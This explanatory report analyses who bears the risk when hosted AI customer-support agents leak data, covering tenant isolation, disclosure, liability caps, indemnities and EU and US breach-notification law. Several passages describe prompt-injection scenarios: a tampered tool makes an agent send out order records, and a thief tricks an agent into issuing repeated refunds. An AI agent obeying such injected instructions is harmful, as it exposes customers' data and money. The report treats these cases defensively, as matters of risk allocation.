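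Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* acknowledges that an agent can be "working as designed" while taking steps a person would be unlikely to approve. Checking whether software behaves as designed is a good test for ordinary faults, but it can't show whether a default is acceptable, because the design itself is in dispute.

### Damage that begins with a customer

Modal rents computing power to companies that run AI programs. In July 2026, it said that a breach had involved an endpoint (a network address where a program accepts requests) that one customer had left open to anyone, and not Modal's own platform.

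By Modal's account, the argument from control puts most of the responsibility on the customer, because only the customer knows whether its program is meant for the public, as many are. But a platform may have been able to prevent the breach even if its own systems were not breached. It could require a login by default, or warn customers whose programs accept commands from strangers. A platform's position starts to resemble Vercel's if it leaves endpoints open by default and says little about it, but a customer who ignores a clear warning and leaves an endpoint open has little reason to complain.

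The attack on Zeabur also began with a chat program that a customer had left open to the public, but the attacker went on to reach other customers' keys. Zeabur accepted responsibility for limiting that damage. The argument from control supports this, because the customer could have closed its chat program but could not change what the shared cluster's network allowed, and the other customers controlled neither.

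CoSAI's rule of one accountable party still holds in this case if the chat program and the cluster's network count as separate components. It would fail if investigators treated the attack as a single event and looked for one company to blame. If the attacker had read only the first customer's chats, Zeabur's position would have been much closer to Modal's.

Prompt injection complicates the argument because nobody fully controls it. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic says it trains its models to recognise injected instructions, monitors live traffic and hires outside testers, but concedes that even together these measures are no guarantee. Each company involved can reduce the risk, but some will remain, so the customer normally still has to decide whether an agent should do the job at all.

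### The providers' case and the customers' case

Providers point out that they don't choose what customers connect. Anthropic asks customers to think carefully about an agent's tools, data, permissions and surroundings, because the same agent carries different risks on a company network and on a personal phone. Anthropic's products let users allow an action, block it or require approval each time. Replywell can't know whether Larkfield's order notes contain medical details about deliveries to a care home. If it treated every tenant's data as sensitive, it would have to ask for permission so often that people would stop reading the requests.

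A provider also has less control than its customers may think. Replywell can't change the model's weights or the sandbox company's kernel, and it may be too small to negotiate with either supplier. If providers had to answer for every fault in the model and the sandbox, small providers might disappear, leaving customers dependent on a few large ones.

Customers reply that they can't inspect how a provider isolates tenants. Larkfield can't read Replywell's database queries, and testing the isolation by trying to reach another tenant's data could be illegal. Larkfield also can't change a default it doesn't know about, and Replywell can release a new feature with a risky setting already on.

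Providers can also change the terms after a customer has chosen a service. Securosis (2026), a security research firm, writes that regulated companies used Amazon Bedrock because AWS guaranteed that their prompts would stay inside AWS, where the model companies couldn't access them. It accuses AWS of breaking that guarantee in June 2026, when it began offering Claude Fable 5. If Securosis is right, a customer could have chosen Bedrock carefully and still lost this protection through a decision it had no part in.

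Independent audits give customers some evidence of a provider's security. AWS has outside auditors test its security regularly, and CoSAI suggests that customers ask an agent provider for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. CoSAI also wants evidence that people can stop the most autonomous agents, with tests every month or after each deployment. An audit is stronger evidence than a provider's promise, but it covers only selected controls over a past period. An audit of Asana that ended in April 2025 could not have covered the MCP server that Asana released on 1 May.

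The providers' argument is strong for connections and permissions but weak for isolation and defaults. Larkfield should be responsible for giving its support agent access to payroll. Choosing to store its orders with Replywell shouldn't make it responsible for a missing tenant filter, because every customer of a hosted agent has to store some data with the provider.

### Flaws that leave customers nothing to patch

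When a company finds a flaw in software that customers install, it has to tell them, because the flaw stays until they update. The flaw usually gets a public CVE number, as Copy Fail did, which security teams can match against the software they run. In a hosted service, the provider can fix the flaw for everyone overnight, so it has less reason to publish anything, and customers have no copy of the software to scan.

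In 2024, Microsoft and Google Cloud each announced that they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in their cloud services, even when customers didn't need to take any action. These policies help, but they depend on how the provider rates each flaw. AWS rated the severity of the Amazon Quick flaw as "none", so it would not qualify under such a policy. ServiceNow's cooperating agents raise a more basic problem, because a provider that regards a behaviour as intended won't rate it as a flaw at all.

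A customer may still have work to do after the fix. Google and Varonis, for example, recommended that Dialogflow customers review past changes. The fix stopped future attacks but didn't show whether someone had already read a customer's conversations. If someone had, the customer might need to replace keys or warn its own shoppers.

To check, Larkfield would need to know when the flaw began and ended, which features it affected, and what misuse would look like in the logs. It would also need to know what the provider means by "no evidence of exploitation". The phrase could mean that engineers searched complete logs and found nothing, or that the logs couldn't have shown an attack.

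Late disclosure can make the check impossible. Google finished fixing the Dialogflow flaw about seven months after Varonis reported it. A customer that keeps logs for 90 days and learned of the flaw on the day of the final fix would have had logs for less than half of that period. A provider could prevent this by preserving the relevant logs as soon as it receives a report, even if it announces the flaw later.

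Providers have a good reason not to disclose a flaw before fixing it, since the details would help attackers. That reason mostly disappears after the fix, because customers no longer run the old version. Dify is an exception, because some companies run their own copies. The remaining objection is that frequent notices would bury the important ones. To avoid this, a provider could list every fixed isolation flaw on a public page and email only the customers whose data the flaw could have exposed.

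Even then, the notice might not reach the people who need it. A sandbox company would notify its customer, Replywell, but has probably never heard of Larkfield. Larkfield would only learn that its order data was at risk if Replywell worked out which tenants used the affected machines and passed the warning on.

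## What contracts and law require when something goes wrong

Replywell may have a legal duty to pass that warning on, because data protection law requires companies to report many leaks of personal data. Whether Replywell also has to pay for Larkfield's losses depends mainly on their contract.

### One breach and three contracts

Suppose an attacker breaks into the cloud company that hosts Replywell's servers and copies the session logs of all 4,000 tenants. Larkfield's logs hold the names, addresses, orders and complaints of 200,000 shoppers. Larkfield has a contract with Replywell, which has its own contracts with the cloud host and the model company, so Larkfield would normally claim from Replywell, and Replywell could then claim from the host.

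Sierra is a real company that sells customer-support agents much like Replywell's, so its terms are a fair guide to what Larkfield could expect. Sierra's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) requires the company to maintain reasonable safeguards and holds it responsible if its sub-processors, the outside companies that handle personal data for it, fail to meet their obligations. Under such terms, Replywell could not avoid a claim just by blaming the host.

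Larkfield would still have to show that someone had broken an obligation, and even a host with reasonable safeguards can lose data to an attacker who uses a flaw nobody knew about. A missing tenant filter should be easier to claim for. Sierra's terms, for example, commit to isolating each customer's material by a unique tenant identifier. If Replywell made the same commitment and then released a query without the filter, Larkfield could point to the specific measure that failed.

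Contracts also define breaches differently. Sierra counts a breach as a security incident only if it is "attributable to Sierra", so the parties could dispute whether a break-in at a host counts. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) uses a broader definition that includes data held by its sub-processors and others acting on its behalf.

### How far a cap can fall below the loss

A liability cap is the most one party has to pay the other, however large the loss. Sierra's *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) sets the cap at the fees the customer paid in the 12 months before the first event. The cap doubles if Sierra's breach of its data processing terms causes a security incident. Multiple claims do not raise the cap.

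Suppose Larkfield pays Replywell $30,000 a year on these terms, and the breach has the following invented costs.

| Cost to Larkfield | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigators and lawyers | $180,000 |
| Letters and a helpline for 200,000 shoppers, at $1.50 each | $300,000 |
| Refunds to thieves who used the stolen order details | $40,000 |
| Lost sales | $400,000 |
| Total | $920,000 |

Sierra's agreement excludes lost revenue and indirect losses, even after a security incident. Excluding the lost sales leaves $520,000. Replywell might argue that some of the other costs are also indirect. Even if Larkfield won all of these arguments, it would receive at most $60,000, or 6.5% of its total loss.

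If D is the loss that counts under the contract, F is the past year's fees and k is the multiple in the cap, the most Larkfield can recover is

min(D, kF)

A doubled cap would cover a $520,000 loss only if Larkfield paid $260,000 a year in fees. Those fees depend on how much Larkfield uses the agent, while the loss depends on how many people's data the agent holds, so the two need not rise together. The cap would be even lower if Larkfield were a new customer. After two months of fees, it would be $10,000 when doubled, even if Larkfield had connected ten years of orders on the first day.

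The model companies' terms are no more generous. Anthropic limits its liability to 12 months' fees and excludes indirect losses, with no higher limit for security incidents. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* let customers claim indirect losses if OpenAI broke its security commitments, but the 12-month cap still applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The version dated January 2026 keeps the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Larkfield would not recover more by claiming its lost sales, because its other losses already exceed the cap.

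The compensation available also shrinks further up the supply chain. Suppose Replywell earns $120 million a year from its tenants and pays $20 million to its model supplier and $6 million to its hosting supplier. If both suppliers cap their liability at a year's fees, Replywell can recover at most $26 million from them under those caps.

| Claim | Fees in the past year | Most the supplier owes |
|---|---|---|
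| Larkfield against Replywell | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| All 4,000 tenants against Replywell | $120 million | $240 million |
| Replywell against the model company | $20 million | $20 million |
| Replywell against the cloud host | $6 million | $6 million |

If every tenant claimed the maximum, Replywell would owe two years' revenue. It could recover $6 million from the host whose failure caused the loss, which is $1,500 per tenant. Replywell would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone, and the unpaid tenants' claims would then be worth little.

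Larkfield can try to negotiate, because a signed order form overrides Sierra's standard terms where it explicitly changes them. It could ask for a fixed liability limit of, say, $1 million for data breaches, a list of the costs that count as direct losses, and proof of insurance. A bank is more likely to get these than a shop that pays $30,000. If one breach affects every tenant, a $20 million insurance policy comes to only $5,000 per tenant.

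### Indemnities, outside tools and the agent's own actions

An indemnity is a promise to defend another company against an outsider's claim and pay any resulting judgment or settlement. Sierra, Anthropic and OpenAI all indemnify their customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but none of these indemnities covers data breaches. If shoppers sued Larkfield over the stolen logs, Larkfield would have to pay for its own defence and then try to recover the cost under the cap.

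Customers often promise more in return. Sierra's customers must defend it against claims that their data, or an agent they developed, violates someone's privacy or breaks a law, and the caps don't apply to this promise. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) require customers to cover third-party claims "arising from or relating to any Customer Data", including claims by shoppers. Read alone, those words could include a claim over data that Intercom leaked, though a court might well reject that reading.

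Customers bear most of the risk from tools they connect. Sierra accepts no responsibility for bugs that such a tool causes "in whole or in part". OpenAI's 2025 agreement explicitly excludes third parties' security failures, and under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers use outside apps at their own risk. If an attacker altered Larkfield's parcel-tracking tool and it caused the agent to send out order records, Larkfield would probably have to claim from the tool's developer, who may owe nothing if the tool was free.

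The vendors also make customers responsible for what agents do. OpenAI's terms do this for its agentic features, and Sierra has similar terms for Horizon, whose agents act without a person reviewing each step. Under Sierra's terms, any action that follows the customer's configuration counts as authorised by the customer.

This could decide who pays for a prompt injection. Suppose Larkfield lets the agent issue refunds of up to $500, and a thief tricks it into issuing 100 refunds of $400. Each refund is within the limit, so Larkfield would probably bear the $40,000 loss. Sierra must still run the underlying platform properly, but Larkfield would have to show that the platform had failed, not just that the thief had tricked the model.

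New features carry extra risk because they may be released as betas. Intercom does not apply its usual security measures to beta features and accepts no liability for them. OpenAI's 2025 agreement took the same approach. Asana's leak came from a recently released MCP server, so a customer connecting an agent to a similar feature should check whether the vendor still calls it a beta.

### Who has to tell whom under EU law

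Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Larkfield is the controller of its shoppers' data and Replywell is its processor. The cloud host and the model company are sub-processors. Sierra and OpenAI describe themselves as processors in their terms.

A company's role depends on what it does as well as what its contract calls it. A vendor that uses personal data for its own purposes can become a controller for that use. Intercom fine-tunes some of Fin's models on customer data and uses those models in the product it sells to all its customers. If such data still identified people, lawyers could argue over whether the vendor was improving the service for each customer or pursuing its own purpose.

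Controllers and processors must both have security that suits the risk. A processor needs the controller's permission to use sub-processors, must impose the same data protection obligations on them, and remains liable to the controller if they fail to meet those obligations. Customers usually approve a whole list of sub-processors in advance. OpenAI gives customers 30 days to object to a new sub-processor, and Sierra gives them 10. If OpenAI can't resolve an objection, either side may end the agreement, which leaves a small customer with little bargaining power.

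The GDPR requires a processor to tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", but sets no limit in hours. The controller must then report the breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, treats a controller as aware once its processor has told it. If the risk to people is high, the controller must also tell them without undue delay.

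Suppose the cloud host discovers the break-in on 1 October and tells Replywell on 3 October. Replywell spends five days working out which tenants are affected and tells Larkfield on 8 October. Larkfield then has until 11 October to tell the regulator. The regulator could learn of the breach ten days after the host did without anyone missing the 72-hour deadline, though it might still decide Replywell's five days were too long.

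Larkfield could ask Replywell to agree to a fixed deadline for giving notice, such as 24 hours, with details to follow. Neither Sierra nor OpenAI sets a deadline in hours in its standard terms. Sierra sends its notice to a contact named by the customer. The customer has to keep the contact details current, or a warning could go to someone who has left the company.

The gap is larger for secrets that aren't personal data. Sierra's duty to report incidents covers only personal data, and its confidentiality terms don't separately require it to report a leak. If a thief took Larkfield's supplier prices, a vendor with these terms might have no contractual duty to tell Larkfield. The doubled cap would not apply either. An access token may also fall outside the definition of personal data, even though it opens a database of such data. Larkfield should ask for notice of any unauthorised access to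 its data or credentials.

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it doesn't limit what shoppers can claim under the GDPR from the controller or the processor. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions. Any company responsible for part of the harm can be made to pay for all of it, and can then recover the others' shares from them. Regulators can also fine either company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to secure personal data or give notice of a breach.

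### How fast companies have given notice

Asana, Zeabur and Northflank published or sent notices with enough detail to measure how long their customers waited.

| Company | Learned of the problem | First notice to customers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asana | 4 June 2025 | 16 June 2025 | 12 days |
| Zeabur | 28 August 2026, 02:34 | 28 August 2026, 08:53 | 6 hours 19 minutes |
| Northflank | 30 October 2026, 11:43 | 30 October 2026, 13:40 | 1 hour 57 minutes |

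The 72-hour deadline applies to the controller, so Asana's 12-day delay did not in itself break it. For a European customer that first heard of the leak on 16 June, the 72 hours would have started then. Whether Asana's delay was undue depends on what it was doing in the meantime. Identifying the affected customers takes time, and Asana had already taken the server offline. But it could have sent a short warning first, so that customers could check their summaries for other companies' data before those summaries spread.

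Zeabur was much faster, but its first notice understated the scope, and the corrected one came 14.5 hours after the first report of abuse. The early notice was still better than none, because thieves may test a stolen key within minutes. The attacker had already been active for 24 hours before Zeabur knew, and no notification deadline can shorten that period.

Vercel is harder to measure because it identified affected customers in stages. Customers it identified later may have read the first announcement and reasonably concluded that their keys were safe. A vendor should therefore state in its first notice which customers it has ruled out and which it is still checking.

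### A proposal for 96 hours

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's breach-reporting rule as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Controllers would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the regulator, and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. The Council, which represents EU governments, backed both changes on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament could begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position. The 72-hour rule therefore remains the law as of December 2026.

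The law firm White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference, because companies' first reports are brief and the details follow later. The higher threshold matters more. A leak of names and furniture orders puts people at some risk, for example from convincing fake delivery messages. Larkfield would probably have to report such a leak today, but under the proposal it could argue that the risk was not high.

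### What other EU laws add

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold as products. It covers an online service only if the product's maker is responsible for designing the service and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An agent that Larkfield uses through a website is therefore outside the Act. If Replywell also sold an app for Larkfield's staff, the Act would cover the app and the server functions it depends on. Makers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including keeping an inventory of components and checking those from third parties, begin on 11 December 2027.

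NIS2, a directive that works through national laws, fills some of this gap. It covers cloud services, including software that customers rent online, if the company has at least 50 employees or exceeds certain financial limits. Replywell would probably be covered, but a furniture retailer generally would not. A covered company must manage the security risks of its direct suppliers, so Replywell would have to assess its model company and cloud host. Covered companies must also tell customers about significant incidents that are likely to disrupt their service. A data leak may not disrupt the service, so the GDPR and the contract still matter.

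The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It regulates vendors mostly through their customers' contracts. A bank that rented Replywell's agent would need terms on security, data locations, help during incidents and termination. If the agent supported a critical function, the bank would also need the right to inspect Replywell and a plan for ending its use of the agent. Sierra's security terms refer to a separate DORA addendum for such customers. Larkfield has no right to these terms, but it may benefit if a bank's inspection leads Replywell to fix a system that all tenants share.

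One breach can require several reports. The Commission wanted a single EU-wide entry point for these reports, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*. The Council prefers one in each member state, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. For now, these are the main deadlines.

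| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller | Within 72 hours of awareness | Further details in stages |
| NIS2 | A covered provider | Within 24 hours of awareness | At 72 hours, then within a month |
| DORA | A financial company | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and 24 hours of awareness | An update within 72 hours, then a final report |
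| Cyber Resilience Act | The product's maker | Within 24 hours of awareness | At 72 hours, then a final report |

The supply-chain rule in the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider of such a system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get. Larkfield's agent, which handles refunds for lamps, is not high-risk. Larkfield could take on a provider's duties if it used the agent to screen job applicants, but Intercom's *Terms & Policies* forbid customers from changing an AI product's purpose in this way.

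The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposal to delay them by 16 months, to December 2027. The EU adopted the AI part of its reforms on 29 June 2026, and a company with a high-risk agent should take its start date from the adopted law, not the proposal. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must give companies like Replywell documentation of a model's abilities and limits, but it need not explain how they keep customers' caches apart.

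New EU product liability rules cover software first sold after 9 December 2026, including software supplied as an online service. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed personal files, but not for a leak alone. Companies such as Larkfield can't claim under these rules.

### The position in the United States

Every US state has its own law on notifying people of data breaches, but there is no general federal one. The state laws typically require the company that owns the data to tell the people affected, and a vendor that holds the data to tell the owner. California requires the vendor to tell the owner immediately after discovering the breach. Since January 2026, the owner has generally had 30 days from its own discovery of the breach to tell the Californians affected.

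State laws usually protect narrower kinds of data than the GDPR, such as a name combined with a social security number or a financial account. In many states, Larkfield would not have to give notice if its stolen logs contained only names, addresses and orders. It might therefore have to report a breach affecting its German shoppers but not an identical one affecting its shoppers in Ohio.

The Salesloft Drift theft shows how much stolen data can fall outside these laws. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a law firm's client alert, victims mostly reported losing business contact details, sales records and support messages. The alert advised clients to replace credentials and guard against invoice fraud, and did not discuss lawsuits. Companies in regulated industries had more rules to check. Harika (2025), in *The Salesloft Drift OAuth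 Supply-Chain Attack*, lists American financial privacy and accounting laws, payment card rules and the GDPR among the immediate concerns for financial firms.

A person whose work email address was in the stolen data would have trouble winning damages in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required each person claiming damages to show concrete harm, and held that a risk of future harm was not enough by itself. A company that had to replace hundreds of keys could show its costs more easily, but any liability cap in its contract with the vendor could limit how much it recovers.

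### What audits and certificates test

If Larkfield can recover only a small part of its loss, it has good reason to check Replywell's security before signing. Vendors usually respond to such checks with audit reports and certificates. Sierra has a SOC 2 Type II report, a certificate for ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and a report from outside penetration testers, who try to break into its systems at least once a year. Some vendors also have a certificate for ISO 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI systems.

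| Evidence | Tenant isolation | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Tests the controls the company has described, often on a sample | Often leaves out controls that suppliers operate |
| ISO 27001 | Checks that the company assesses the risk and manages its controls | Checks that it has a process for managing suppliers |
| ISO 42001 | Says little about it directly | Checks that it has assigned responsibilities for AI suppliers |
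| Penetration test | Tests it directly if the testers attack one account from another | Usually stops at the suppliers' systems |

A good audit can miss a leak because the auditor checks only a sample of changes. Suppose Replywell makes 1,000 code changes in a year, and an auditor picks 25 at random to check that a second engineer approved each one. If a single change removed a tenant filter from a query, there is a 2.5% chance that it is in the sample. Even if it is, the auditor would check only that the change was approved and would not read the query.

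A SOC 2 report's conclusions can also depend on what other companies do. If the report leaves out the cloud host's controls, it should list what the auditor assumed the host would do, and Larkfield would need the host's own report to check those assumptions. SOC 2 reports often list tasks for customers too. Sierra's security terms include a similar list, and one of the tasks is controlling access to any system the customer connects to the agent. If the customer has given the agent a token that can access every order, the vendor's clean report is no evidence that the token's access is narrow enough.

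An ISO certificate applies only to the products, offices and activities in its stated scope. A vendor could hold a valid certificate that leaves out a new agent product or a company the vendor bought last year. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 agreement that its beta services had not undergone the same auditing as its other services.

Larkfield is unlikely to get much further by inspecting a large supplier itself. OpenAI allows an audit at most once a year, at the customer's expense, and may provide a summary of its existing reports instead where the law permits. A small customer will probably learn more from a few precise questions. Larkfield should ask Replywell whether the last penetration test used two tenant accounts, whether it covered the caches, agent memory and tool connections, and which of those Replywell has changed since.
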